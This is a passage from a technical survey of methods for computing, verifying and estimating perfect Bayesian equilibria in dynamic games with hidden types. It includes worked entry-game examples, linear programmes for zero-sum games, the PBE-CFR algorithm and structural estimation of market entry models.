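μ_i(θ_-i|h,a,θ_i) · Σ_{θ′_-i} μ_i(θ′_-i|h,θ_i) · π_-i(a_-i|h,θ′_-i) = μ_i(θ_-i|h,θ_i) · π_-i(a_-i|h,θ_-i).

As before, the product form accepts any belief after an action that no type takes, so the solver can use whatever belief makes Z smallest. In the entry game with a private signal, it may return the equilibrium in which both types of incumbent accommodate because entrants would take a fight as proof of weakness. It may also give the two entrants inconsistent beliefs, such as 0.1 after signal h and 0.9 after signal l, even though h is evidence that the incumbent is tough. The analyst can prevent this inconsistency by making the outsider's belief the unknown and deriving both entrants' beliefs from it. Also requiring that belief to be at least 0.4 after a fight leaves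 only the equilibrium in which the tough incumbent fights.

The equation should link each history to the one just before it, as it does here. The earlier form uses the probability of reaching a history from the start of the game, so it would leave every belief after a surprise unrestricted, which can invalidate the one-shot tests.

Many solvers also assume that the constraints holding with equality at the solution have linearly independent gradients, and this assumption can fail here. A decision point with m actions and known beliefs has m + 1 unknowns, which are the m probabilities and one value. In equilibrium, each of the m complementary pairs contributes at least one equality, and the probabilities must sum to one, so there are at least m + 1 equalities. If an unused action ties with the best, the equalities outnumber the unknowns and the gradients are dependent. Zhang and Zhu make the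 same count for their model and call the independence condition relatively restrictive. Bayes' rule also creates dependence, because when no type takes an action, the gradient of the product equation is a linear combination of the gradients of the constraints π = 0. Solvers may therefore slow down near an equilibrium or stop without confirming that they have found one. The analyst can still compute Z at the final point, because Z doesn't depend on the gradients.

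### Alternating between strategies and beliefs

If the beliefs are known, the problem breaks into small pieces. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, use this in a game between the defender of a computer network and a user. The user may be legitimate or an attacker, the defender may be sophisticated or primitive, and neither knows the other's type. Each player's belief may depend on its own type. A state x summarises past actions, for instance which computer the user has reached. For each stage and state, they solve

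maximise Σ_i Σ_{θ_i} α_i(θ_i) · [ Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i|x,θ_i) · Q_i(x,θ_i,a_i) − V_i(x,θ_i) ] subject to V_i ≥ Q_i,

with any positive weights α_i. This is the zero-gap programme for one stage with its sign reversed. A one-stage game with finitely many types and actions always has an equilibrium, so the maximum is zero. The full method has four steps:

1. Guess the beliefs at every state.
2. Solve the one-stage programmes from the last stage back to the first.
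3. Update the beliefs forward, using the strategies just found.
4. Stop if these strategies are still optimal under the new beliefs, up to a tolerance ε. Otherwise return to step 2.

Each round needs only one belief per state and type, but the rounds may never settle. In their 2018 paper, Huang and Zhu write that if the iteration does not converge, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium exists. They give no proof, and the entry game without a signal is a counterexample. A tough incumbent always fights, and the rest goes round in a circle:

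| Round | Belief after a fight that the incumbent is tough | Entrant after a fight | Weak incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Enters | Accommodates |
| 2 | 1 | Stays out | Fights |
| 3 | 0.4 | Enters | Accommodates |

Yet the game does have an equilibrium, as shown earlier. The solver may fail to find it even when starting from the equilibrium belief of ½, because it may pick the wrong probability for the indifferent entrant.

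The 2019 paper accepts approximate equilibria and reports quick convergence. The players' beliefs are also approximate, because they depend on the current state and not on the actions that led there. In the version based on full histories, the update formula includes the player's own action probability, which the 2018 formula correctly leaves out. As a result, a player who takes an action that its own strategy rules out returns to its prior belief and forgets what it had learned about its opponent.

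The case study has three stages. First the user sends emails to employees, managers or fake profiles, while the defender decides whom to train against phishing. Then the user may request higher privileges, which the defender permits or restricts. Finally the user sends commands to the sensors of a simulated chemical plant, with or without encryption, and the defender chooses how closely to monitor them. The stages have 2, 3 and 4 possible states respectively, so each backward pass solves nine programmes with 12 or 16 unknowns. Huang and Zhu solve them with software that can call BARON, a global solver.

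A sophisticated defender earns up to 56% more than a primitive one. Preventing the attacker from gathering useful intelligence beforehand raises the defender's payoff by up to 41% and lowers the attacker's by up to 38%. The defender does best when both types are known. Not knowing the user's type costs a sophisticated defender $55,570 if the attacker knows the defender's type, but $35,570 if the attacker doesn't. The second figure is 64% of the first, a reduction of 36%, though the paper calls it a reduction of 64%. All these figures depend on assumed payoffs, and Huang and Zhu regard finding the right payoffs and actions as the main challenge of their approach.

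### Two players with opposed interests

The problem becomes much easier if one player's gain is always the other's loss. The two players' expected payoffs at the start of the game then sum to zero, so they cancel when we add the two gaps, leaving V_1 + V_2, which is linear. The remaining obstacle is that payoffs contain products of a player's own probabilities in successive periods. The sequence form, introduced by Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, removes these products by treating each one as a single unknown.

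Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games*, apply this idea to games with independent, fixed types and public actions. Players don't see their payoffs until the end. Let x(θ_1,h,a_1) be the prior probability of θ_1 times the probabilities with which player 1, at that type, takes its own actions along h and then a_1. Let u be player 1's payoff in one period, p_1 and p_2 the priors, and U(θ_2,h) an unknown for each type of player 2 and each history. Player 1's problem is then to maximise Σ_{θ_2} p_2(θ_2) · U(θ_2,start) subject to

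- U(θ_2,h) ≤ Σ_{θ_1,a_1} x(θ_1,h,a_1) · u(θ,a) + Σ_{a_1} U(θ_2,(h,a)) for every θ_2, h and a_2;
- Σ_{a_1′} x(θ_1,(h,a),a_1′) = x(θ_1,h,a_1), with Σ_{a_1} x(θ_1,start,a_1) = p_1(θ_1) and x ≥ 0.

U is zero after the last period. The first constraint contains player 2's Bellman inequalities, reversed because player 2 minimises player 1's payoff. The programme is linear and contains no beliefs. At the solution, U on the path of play is the value player 2 expects at h, multiplied by the total probability of player 1's past actions. This probability is the product of the Bayes' rule denominators from past periods, and because U already includes it, the programme never has to divide by it. Dividing x at one history by x at the previous one gives player 1's strategy. The dual linear programme gives player 2's.

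As Li and colleagues note, the size of the linear programme grows linearly with the number of types, polynomially with the number of actions and exponentially with the number of periods. With two types and two actions each, the five-period game needs 2,046 unknowns, 1,364 inequalities and 682 equations, and the ten-period game needs about 2.1 million unknowns. The zero-gap programme for the five-period game would have 5,452 unknowns, many of them multiplied together.

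Suppose an attacker knows which of two servers holds valuable data, and the defender considers both equally likely. In each of two periods the attacker attacks one server and the defender guards one. The attacker earns 1 each time it attacks the right server while it is unguarded. The value of the game is ¾. In the first period the attacker ignores what it knows and picks a server at random, which earns ¼ on average. In the second it attacks the right server, which the defender guards half the time, and earns ½ on average. Attacking the right server in the first period would also earn ½ in that period, but the defender could then infer which server it is and guard it in the second. In the solution to the defender's programme, the defender guards each server with probability ½ in the first period and then, with probability ¾, guards the server that was attacked.

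This strategy depends on the history, which takes a lot of memory to store in a long game. The public belief isn't a convenient replacement, because it depends on both players' strategies, and Orpa and Li (2020) observe in *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies* that opponents in many security problems don't share theirs. Li and colleagues therefore give each player a summary that it can compute alone. The summary contains the public belief about the player's own type and a "regret" for each type the opponent might have. For the defender, the regret is what an attacker of that type would have earned so far, minus the ¾ that the defender was prepared to concede.

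In the example, both regrets start at −¾. Suppose the attacker attacks the left server while the defender guards the right one. If the data are on the left, the attacker has earned 1, so the regret for that type rises to ¼ and the other stays at −¾. The defender now guards the left server with probability 1, which limits both types to a final regret of ¼. If the defender had guarded the left server in the first period, both regrets would still be −¾ and it would now guard each server with probability ½. The average of 1 and ½ is the probability of ¾ found above. The defender needs to remember only the two regrets, however many periods the game lasts.

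For an infinite discounted game, Li and colleagues stop the calculation after a fixed number of periods. Each period they add multiplies the bound on the resulting error in the game's value by the discount factor. Orpa and Li allow the types to change. They divide a long game into short windows, solve a linear programme for each window, and bound how far the worst-case result falls short of the game's value.

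These programmes guarantee optimal play only from the start of the game. If the opponent makes a mistake, the solution may not exploit it, since the constraints require only that the mistake not benefit the opponent. The strategy can then violate V_i ≥ Q_i at the history after the mistake, so it needn't be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### Following a path to an equilibrium

With more than two players, or without opposed interests, a computer can start from an easier game and change it gradually into the original one. Cao and Dang do this by adding a logarithmic term to the payoffs that penalises very small probabilities. In the simplest version, a player at one decision point maximises

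Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i) · Q_i(a_i) + t · Σ_{a_i} ln π_i(a_i),

where t > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating gives

π_i(a_i) · [ V_i − Q_i(a_i) ] = t for every action,

where V_i is now the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. This is the complementarity condition with t in place of zero. If t is large, all actions are nearly equally likely and the solution is easy to find. The computer then follows the solution in small steps until t is almost zero.

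In the entry game without a signal, let the tough incumbent always fight and the entrant always enter after accommodation. The path for the other two probabilities is:

| t | Weak incumbent fights | Entrant stays out after a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.565 | 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.754 | 0.425 |
| 0.01 | 0.686 | 0.339 |
| Limit as t falls to 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The path leads to the equilibrium that the alternating method missed. On the way, the fighting probability overshoots its equilibrium value and is 0.754 at t = 0.1. In other games a path may turn back, and the program then has to raise t for a while before lowering it again.

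If every decision point has such a penalty, every history along the path has positive probability, so the solver can no longer choose beliefs freely. Cao and Dang's paper on sequential equilibrium uses an entropy term for this purpose. They tested a MATLAB implementation in numerical experiments. They report that an earlier path-following method by Turocy, based on logistic choice probabilities, may fail to reach the desired accuracy. Each path finds only one equilibrium, so an analyst who wants others has to start from different points or change the penalty.

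### What "tractable" means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some power of the size of the input. The linear programmes above are tractable if the input is the full game tree. But a few lines can describe a game with many periods, and the tree is exponentially larger than that description.

When players' interests are not opposed, the problem can be hard even if the tree is small. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for three-player games, and Chen and Deng proved it for two-player games. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and it includes computing approximate Brouwer fixed points. A fast general method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in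 the class. Finding an equilibrium of a one-period game with one type per player is a special case of the zero-gap programme, so the programme is at least as hard. Finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be harder still. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified payoff.

Hidden information makes problems with short descriptions harder to solve, even when the players' goals don't conflict. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning for one decision maker who can't see the state is PSPACE-complete, a class believed to be harder than NP. Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that for two players with the same goal but different observations, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which provably rules out a polynomial-time method. Both results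 concern problems with hidden states and noisy observations, so they don't show that games with independent types and public actions are equally hard.

### Choosing between the two routes

If two players have opposed interests and the game tree fits in memory, the linear programme is the obvious choice because it has no false local minima. In other games, the choice depends mostly on the number of periods. With two players, two types and two actions each, there are fewer histories than the 10,201 points of the earlier belief grid through the seventh period, but 16,384 in the eighth. The joint programme is therefore better suited to short games, and it also needs no interpolation between grid points. For long games with few players and types, backward recursion over beliefs is usually the only practical option.

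In short games, the joint programme can also let strategies depend on the full history, so it can find the equilibrium of the earlier game of hidden valuables, which backward recursion over beliefs alone cannot. It is also useful when types are correlated and change over time, provided that each type includes everything the player privately remembers. The analyst can add constraints to it, for example on off-path beliefs or on a player's payoff.

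The approximate strategies from a backward pass on a coarse grid are also a good starting point for the joint solver, which can then remove the interpolation error. If the solver stops with Z well above zero, the starting point may have been close to a local minimum, or there may be no exact equilibrium near the approximate one. It is then worth trying a restart from a different solution of the backward pass before using a global solver.

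## Checking a proposed equilibrium

Checking strategies and beliefs from a solver or a published paper is much easier than finding an equilibrium. With the strategies fixed, the recursions are linear, and each inequality is a comparison of two numbers.

### The procedure

Suppose an analyst receives a strategy and a belief for every player, history and type. The check has five steps:

1. Recompute the beliefs. Start from the prior and apply the update formula at every history, including those that only a deviation can reach, and compare the results with the proposed beliefs. Where the formula gives zero divided by zero, keep the proposed belief and continue updating from it.
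2. Test the beliefs kept in step 1 against whatever the chosen definition of equilibrium requires off the path.
3. Evaluate the strategies. In a finite game, compute V_i and Q_i backward from the last period. In an infinite game with finitely many states, solve V = r + δPV, where r lists the expected current payoffs and P the transition probabilities under the strategies. The solution is V = (I − δP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.
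4. Compute the gap, max over a_i of Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) − V_i(h,θ_i), at every history and for every type.
5. Report the largest gap, with the player, history, type and action where it occurs.

Rounding the equilibrium probabilities in the entry game with a private signal creates small gaps. A weak incumbent now fights with probability 0.22 instead of 2/9, and after a fight, an entrant with signal l stays out with probability 0.11 instead of 1/9. That entrant's recomputed belief is then 0.5025, so entering loses 0.005 on average. It enters with probability 0.89, so its gap is 0.0045. The weak incumbent's gap is 0.0006, and the other four decision points have none. The analyst reports that the largest gap is 0.0045 and that it comes from an entrant with signal l entering after a fight. Few computed strategies would have gaps of exactly zero, so the analyst needs to know how much harm a small gap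 can do.

### How much a longer deviation can gain

Suppose no gap exceeds ε. Let D_i(h,θ_i) = V_i*(h,θ_i) − V_i(h,θ_i) be the most that player i can gain from h on by any change of strategy. For every action,

Q_i*(h,θ_i,a_i) = Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) + δ·E[ D_i at the next history and type ],

because Q_i* and Q_i differ only in their continuation values. Since Q_i is at most V_i + ε, taking the maximum over actions gives

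D_i(h,θ_i) ≤ ε + δ · (the largest D_i next period).

In the last period D_i is at most ε. Substituting backward over T periods gives

D_i ≤ ε · (1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)).

This is at most Tε. In an infinite game with bounded payoffs, the bound is ε/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.95, no deviation can gain more than 8.0ε over 10 periods, 18.5ε over 50 periods or 20ε over an infinite horizon. To guarantee that no deviation in the infinite game gains more than 0.1, the analyst needs every gap to be at most 0.005. A player who forgoes ε in every period reaches the bound exactly. Over an infinite horizon, a payoff of 1 per period is worth 20 in total, so the bound of 20ε amounts to ε per period.

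The bound, like the one-shot principle, holds only when beliefs are consistent. In the earlier example with hidden states L and R, the faulty belief made every gap zero even though a two-step deviation gained 0.5.

Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, prove a tighter bound than Tε for auctions with several rounds. Their bound is the sum of each round's largest gap along the sequence of public beliefs that maximizes this sum. If the largest gaps in three rounds are 0.010, 0.001 and 0.001, no deviation gains more than 0.012, whereas Tε would give 0.030.

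When bidders' values form a continuum, it is impossible to test every type separately. The strategies considered here therefore make the same bid for all types in a small interval. Within each interval, the payoff from that bid is linear in the type, and the best attainable payoff is convex. The gain from deviating is the best attainable payoff minus the payoff from that bid, so it is also convex and is largest at an endpoint. It is therefore enough to test the endpoints of each interval.

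This check has been applied to an auction that sells two goods in sequence. One bidder wants only the first good, another wants only the second, and a third wants both. The computed bound was 0.000147, where bidders value one good at up to 1 and the pair at up to 2. The theorem gives a strict bound, but the program finds best responses by numerical search and random sampling, so the figure is an estimate.

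### Why the average gap can mislead

The five-period game with two types and two actions has 1,364 decision points. If the gap is 3 at one of them and zero at the rest, the average gap is about 0.002. If the analyst weights each gap by the probability of reaching its history, an off-path gap adds nothing to the average.

The whole outcome can depend on such a gap. In the entry game, suppose both types of incumbent accommodate because the entrant would enter after any fight, and suppose a fight doesn't change the entrant's beliefs. After a fight, an entrant with signal h would lose 1/3 by entering. This is the only gap, and its probability-weighted average is zero because nobody fights. But if that entrant stayed out after a fight, a tough incumbent would fight, as shown earlier, so the incumbent types would no longer both accommodate.

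### Testing beliefs after a surprise

Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, tests off-path beliefs by ranking all histories by plausibility. The ranking must meet three conditions:

- Adding an action never makes a history more plausible.
- At every decision point, at least one action leaves plausibility unchanged, and any action that does so must do so for all the histories that the player can't tell apart.
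- Chance moves leave plausibility unchanged.

An assessment is AGM-consistent if histories can be ranked by plausibility in a way that meets two conditions. Players must choose an action with positive probability exactly when it leaves plausibility unchanged. Among histories they can't tell apart, their beliefs must give positive probability to exactly the most plausible ones. AGM stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who developed the underlying theory of belief revision.

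In one of Bonanno's examples, player 1 can end the game or choose a or b. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 moves after a, d or e, without knowing which was chosen. In the proposed strategies, player 1 ends the game, player 2 would choose d, and player 3 would choose an action that is optimal only if e may have been chosen. But since player 2 would choose d, d is more plausible than e, so player 3 must give e probability zero. The assessment therefore fails the check, although its strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

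Bonanno's perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires Bayes' rule among equally plausible histories, even off the equilibrium path. If a player responds to a surprise by choosing between two hidden actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, an observer who learns nothing more must consider the first action nine times as likely as the second.

The result of this test can depend on how the analyst draws the game tree. Suppose a solver returns inconsistent beliefs for the entry game when neither type fights. After a fight, the incumbent is believed to be tough with probability 0.1 given signal h and 0.9 given signal l. The assessment fails if the tree places the signal after the incumbent's move, because Bayes' rule then links the two beliefs. It passes if the tree places the signal first, even though the incumbent never sees the signal and the two games are strategically equivalent. Watson considers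 it undesirable for a solution concept to give different predictions for equivalent games.

*Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (2016) describes stricter tests. In its example, an observer rules out one of player 1's possible moves, then considers it plausible again after player 2 acts unexpectedly, even though player 2 couldn't tell player 1's moves apart. A simple condition prevents this by requiring that an action not change the relative plausibility of histories that the acting player can't distinguish.

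Sequential equilibrium requires two stronger conditions in addition to Bonanno's definition. First, the ranking must be expressible in whole numbers so that the same action adds the same amount to all histories that the acting player can't tell apart. Second, a single probability distribution over all decision histories must fit the strategies and beliefs, and taking the same action after such histories must leave the ratios of their probabilities unchanged. Preserving these ratios in the entry game means that both of the entrant's beliefs must come from a single outsider's belief, wherever the tree places the signal.

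### Three automated tests and a missing condition

Konicki and colleagues provide a separate routine for each part of Bonanno's definition:

- IsSequentRational compares the planned behaviour with every single action at every decision point.
- SatisfiesBayes compares the beliefs with Bayes' rule wherever play arrives with positive probability.
- IsConsistent builds a plausibility ranking from the strategies, adds the comparisons that the beliefs imply, and fails the assessment if they contradict one another.

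The routines return only true or false and compare numbers exactly. To use them on computed strategies, an analyst should allow a tolerance and change the first routine to record the largest gap and its location. SatisfiesBayes also omits the off-path part of Bonanno's Bayes condition.

Strategies can pass all three routines without being an equilibrium. One example is "stop, then b" in the game with L and R, which passes both one-shot tests. SatisfiesBayes doesn't check the belief after continuing because continuing has probability zero, and IsConsistent accepts a ranking in which continuing is more plausible in R than in L.

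Bonanno warns of this in a footnote. The definition lets a player change current and later choices together. An analyst who tests one choice at a time must also require pre-consistency, the condition Hendon and colleagues used for the one-shot principle. Step 1 of the procedure above reveals the error, because the update formula leaves the belief at one half.

### PBE-CFR

Konicki and colleagues also developed PBE-CFR, an algorithm that searches for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in two-player games. It adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which simulates the game many times. After each simulation, CFR updates a running total of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. In two-player zero-sum games, CFR's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

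CFR weights each decision point by the probability that the other player and chance lead to it, so some off-path decision points get no weight. PBE-CFR drops this weight, calculates action values from the player's beliefs, and updates these beliefs after every iteration. At off-path decision points, it gives equal probability to the most plausible histories.

For zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues state a theorem that the largest gap after N iterations is at most Δm/√N, where Δ is the range of payoffs and m is the number of actions at the decision point. With a range of 30 and four actions, the bound after 5,000 iterations is 1.7. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would take 144 million iterations.

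The proof relies on the one-shot principle, but the equal-probability rule can violate the principle's condition on beliefs. Suppose a hidden state is L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1. Stopping yields 1.6. After continuing, action a yields 2 in L and 0 in R, while action b yields 0 in L and 4 in R. The opponent never moves and receives the negative of these payoffs. The best plan is to continue and choose a, with an expected payoff of 1.8.

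PBE-CFR starts with equal probabilities for all actions and histories. Stopping then appears better than continuing (1.6 against 1.5), and b appears better than a (2 against 1). From the second iteration on, the player stops. The decision after continuing is now off path, so the algorithm keeps treating L and R as equally likely there and never switches to a. The average strategy approaches "stop, then b", which isn't even a Nash equilibrium. Carrying forward the player's earlier belief of 0.9 would correct the error.

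No theorem covers games that are not zero-sum, so the only evidence there is from measurements. The test games last three or four rounds. In each round, chance draws an outcome that neither player sees before acting. Player 1 acts, then player 2 sees that action and responds. Both receive random rewards that depend on the outcome and the two actions. Konicki and colleagues ran PBE-CFR on simplified models of these games, about 1,200 for the three-round version and 800 for the four-round version. The table gives the largest gap in each model, averaged over the models. Total payoffs are on the order of 10.

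| Iterations | Three-round games | Four-round games |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

If the beliefs are consistent, the Tε bound limits the gain from any deviation to about 0.02 in the three-round games and 0.04 in the four-round games, on average. Individual models may have much larger gaps. Running ten times as many iterations reduced the gap by only 30% and 15%, respectively, whereas a gap proportional to 1/√N would have fallen by 68%. The gaps may therefore level off above zero.

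These games also leave out signaling, the hardest part of the problem, because neither player knows the hidden outcome when acting. Konicki and colleagues did use PBE-CFR in a bargaining game with private valuations and private outside offers, but they measured how well it helped choose strategies for a simplified model. It did about as well as CFR.

PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR, but its running times were of the same order of magnitude. Its worst-case running time grows in proportion to the number of iterations, the number of histories and the square of the largest number of actions.

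### Symptoms of common faults

The location of the gaps often points to the mistake.

| Symptom | Likely fault | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps at one type only, or types that err in opposite directions | Wrong conditional belief, such as the outsider's belief for every type | Recompute each type's belief from the joint distribution |
| Gaps only off the path | Wrong update rule after a surprise, or a threat that the player would not carry out | Update again from the surprise onward; if the gap remains, the strategy is at fault |
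| Gaps that shrink as the belief grid becomes finer | Discretisation | Halve the grid spacing and compare |
| No gaps, but a longer deviation gains | Beliefs that don't follow from the player's own earlier beliefs | Compute the best payoff from the start using the prior and full histories, without intermediate beliefs |
| Negative gaps | V is not the value of the proposed strategy | Check that V equals the average of Q under the strategy |
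| No gaps, but V disagrees with payoffs computed separately for each combination of types | Wrong continuation value, such as J in place of V | Recompute the continuation for each type |

In the entry game without a signal, grid points at 0.49 and 0.51 leave the entrant with a gap of 0.0022. Points at 0.495 and 0.505 reduce the gap to 0.0011. If the gap stops shrinking on finer grids, the analyst should look for another fault. A gap that shrinks towards zero doesn't prove that an exact equilibrium exists in strategies based on beliefs, since the game of the hidden valuables has no such equilibrium.

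## Estimating payoffs from observed play

Economists who study real markets can see which firms entered, invested or left, but not how much entry cost or how much a rival's presence reduced profits. They therefore have to estimate payoffs from observed choices, whereas earlier sections took the payoffs as known and the strategies as unknown or in doubt. If the firms were playing an equilibrium, every observed choice was at least as good as its alternatives, so the inequality V_i ≥ Q_i constrains the unknown payoffs.

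For example, suppose a firm could sell its plant for 12 and leave a market, but it stays for ever. With δ = 0.9, a constant profit of u per period is worth 10u, so u must be at least 1.2. Researchers combine many conditions of this kind. Let κ stand for the list of unknown payoff parameters. (Papers on estimation usually call it θ, but θ already stands for types.)

### From inequalities to choice probabilities

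Most applications use the standard model, in which private shocks are redrawn independently every period, so J can serve as the continuation value. To predict rival j's behavior, a firm needs only j's choice probabilities P_j(a_j|x), which take the place of beliefs. P_j(a_j|x) is the probability that j chooses action a_j in public state x, averaged over j's shocks.

Firm i's type is now a list of shocks θ_i(a), one for each action. Let ū_i(x,a) be the expected current payoff before the shock, given the rivals' choice probabilities, and let

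q_i(x,a) = ū_i(x,a) + δ·E[ J_i(x′) | x,a ].

The firm chooses a if q_i(x,a) + θ_i(a) is at least as large as the same sum for every other action. The researcher can't see the shocks, so these inequalities only give a probability for each action. Under the usual assumption about the distribution of the shocks (type-I extreme value), it is

P_i(a|x) = exp q_i(x,a) / Σ_a′ exp q_i(x,a′).

The Bellman equation for J also has a simple form:

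J_i(x) = Σ_a P_i(a|x) · [ ū_i(x,a) + 0.577 − ln P_i(a|x) ] + δ·E[ J_i(x′) | x ].

The term 0.577 − ln P_i(a|x) is the average shock to action a in the periods when the firm chooses it. It is large for rare actions because a firm takes them only when the shock strongly favours them.

### Maximising the likelihood under equilibrium constraints

A natural estimate of κ is the value that makes the observed choices most probable. In the nested fixed-point method, which John Rust proposed in 1987 for a single decision maker, a computer tries a value of κ, solves the model, computes the likelihood and moves to another κ. In a game, the computer would have to find every equilibrium at every trial value, since different equilibria give different likelihoods. The likelihood may also jump as κ changes.

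Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed giving the solver everything at once. Egesdal, Lai and Su (2015), in *Estimating dynamic discrete-choice games of incomplete information*, applied this to dynamic games. With m for markets and t for periods, the problem is to

maximise Σ_{i,m,t} ln P_i(a_i^{mt} | x^{mt}) over κ, P and J,

subject to the Bellman equation and the choice-probability equation above, for every firm, state and action. The constraints have to hold only at the end of the search, so the solver never computes equilibria for values of κ that it is about to discard. The two methods give the same estimates if both find the global maximum. Like the zero-gap programme, this problem isn't convex, and researchers need to try several starting points.

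Su and Judd used Rust's model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, and reported that their constrained approach could be faster than nested fixed point. Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models"*, objected that the comparison used a slow version of the older method. They repeated it with Rust's own version, which adds Newton steps, and found the two approaches similar in speed. Rust's model has only one decision maker; in games, the constrained approach also avoids having to compute every equilibrium at each trial parameter value.

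### A test on simulated markets

Egesdal and colleagues tested the method on data from a model with known payoffs. In the main design, five firms decide each period whether to be active in a market of size s, which takes values from 1 to 5 and tends to change slowly. An active firm earns, before its shock,

κ_S·s − κ_N·ln(1 + number of active rivals) − κ_i − κ_E·(1 if it was inactive last period).

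Here κ_i is firm i's fixed cost and κ_E is the cost of entry. An inactive firm earns only its shock. The public state consists of the market size and last period's actions, so there are 5 × 2⁵ = 160 states. Each firm has one value and two choice probabilities per state, so the problem has 2,400 of these unknowns, the same number of constraints, and eight payoff parameters.

They compared constrained likelihood with three methods that need less computation per step:

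- The two-step estimator takes P from the observed frequencies and then chooses κ to fit the data, holding P fixed.
- Nested pseudo-likelihood repeats the second step, each time replacing P with the choice probabilities that the model predicts.
- A damped version moves P only part of the way at each round.

The table shows the average estimate of κ_N from 400 markets observed for ten periods, and the number of data sets on which each method converged. The averages exclude data sets on which the method did not converge. In the middle column, κ_S is 2 instead of 1.

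| Method | True κ_N = 2, five market sizes | True κ_N = 4, five market sizes | True κ_N = 2, fifteen market sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained likelihood | 2.05 (100 of 100) | 4.02 (100 of 100) | 2.04 (50 of 50) |
| Two-step | 0.81 (100 of 100) | 2.30 (100 of 100) | 0.77 (50 of 50) |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood | 1.81 (58 of 100) | none converged | none converged |
| Damped version | 2.04 (100 of 100) | 4.02 (63 of 100) | 1.99 (1 of 50) |

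The two-step estimator always converged and was by far the fastest, but it greatly understated the effect of rivals. Even with five market sizes, 4,000 observations leave an average of only 25 per state, so the observed frequencies are noisy, but the second step treats them as exact. The iterated version can fail for the same reason the alternating method did in the entry game. If each round of responses moves further from an equilibrium, more rounds won't find it.

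Constrained likelihood did worst with little data. When each market was observed only once, its average estimate of κ_N was 2.49 instead of 2, with a standard deviation of 1.54. The damped method averaged 2.08 on the 90 data sets where it converged. With so few observations, very different values of κ probably fit about equally well, a problem known as weak identification. The constrained solver had already found higher likelihoods than the damped method, so a better optimiser would not have helped. Starting from the two-step estimates did reduce the average time per run from 216 seconds to 42.

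### Several equilibria in the data

These experiments don't test the method's most delicate assumption, that all markets in the data play the same equilibrium. In each design, Egesdal and colleagues searched from 100 starting points and found only one equilibrium. If a game has several, constrained likelihood estimates κ together with the single equilibrium that fits best, and it cannot fit a mixture. In the entry game with a private signal, the incumbent fights in 53% of markets in one equilibrium and never in the other. If half the markets played each, the pooled data would show fights in 27% of markets, a rate that neither equilibrium produces.

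A dynamic game can have a huge number of equilibria. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2014), in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, studied two firms that compete on price and can invest in cheaper technology. Because costs never rise, the game can't return to an earlier stage, so their algorithm can find all equilibria by working backward through the stages. It found hundreds of millions, even with a coarse grid of possible costs. But there is only one equilibrium if the firms take turns and the available technology is certain to improve every period.

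Continuous-time models also avoid simultaneous moves, because each firm gets opportunities to act at random moments. This reduces the number of equilibria, though several may remain. It also makes the expectations in the Bellman equation much faster to compute. In a discrete-time game with ten firms and two actions each, a firm must average over 2⁹ = 512 combinations of its rivals' actions. In continuous time, it only has to consider nine rivals moving one at a time.

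Earlier work on these models assumed that the researcher knew how often firms made decisions. Blevins (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, estimates this rate and lets it differ between firms and states. The rate matters because firms may rarely take an action either because it is unattractive or because they seldom consider it. Suppose a company replaces a bus engine about once in ten years. If its manager reviews the engine once a year, the probability of replacement is 0.1 per review, and the choice-probability formula implies that keeping the engine is worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 more than replacing it. With ten reviews a year, the probability is 0.01 and the difference is 4.6. Using Rust's original bus data, Blevins shows that estimating the rates can avoid bias in the estimated costs.

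Most data sets record the state of a market only at fixed intervals, so they don't show the order of moves in between. Blevins recovers the rates from such data by restricting which changes can happen in a single step. A firm that enters, for instance, changes its own status but not its rivals' or the level of demand.

### Inequalities from simulated values

Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, avoid computing an equilibrium at all. Their method has four steps:

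1. Estimate the firms' strategies, and how the public state changes, from the data.
2. Simulate many paths of play under these strategies and average firm i's discounted payoffs to estimate J_i(x; π_i, π_-i, κ).
3. Do the same for alternative strategies π_i′, leaving the rivals' strategies as they are.
4. Find the κ under which the estimated strategies come closest to beating all the alternatives.

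Let g_k(κ) be the value of the observed strategy minus that of the alternative in comparison k, which specifies a firm, a starting state and an alternative. The last step is to

minimise Σ_k ( min{ g_k(κ), 0 } )².

Only violated inequalities add to the sum. The alternatives may be small changes to the whole strategy or departures at a single state.

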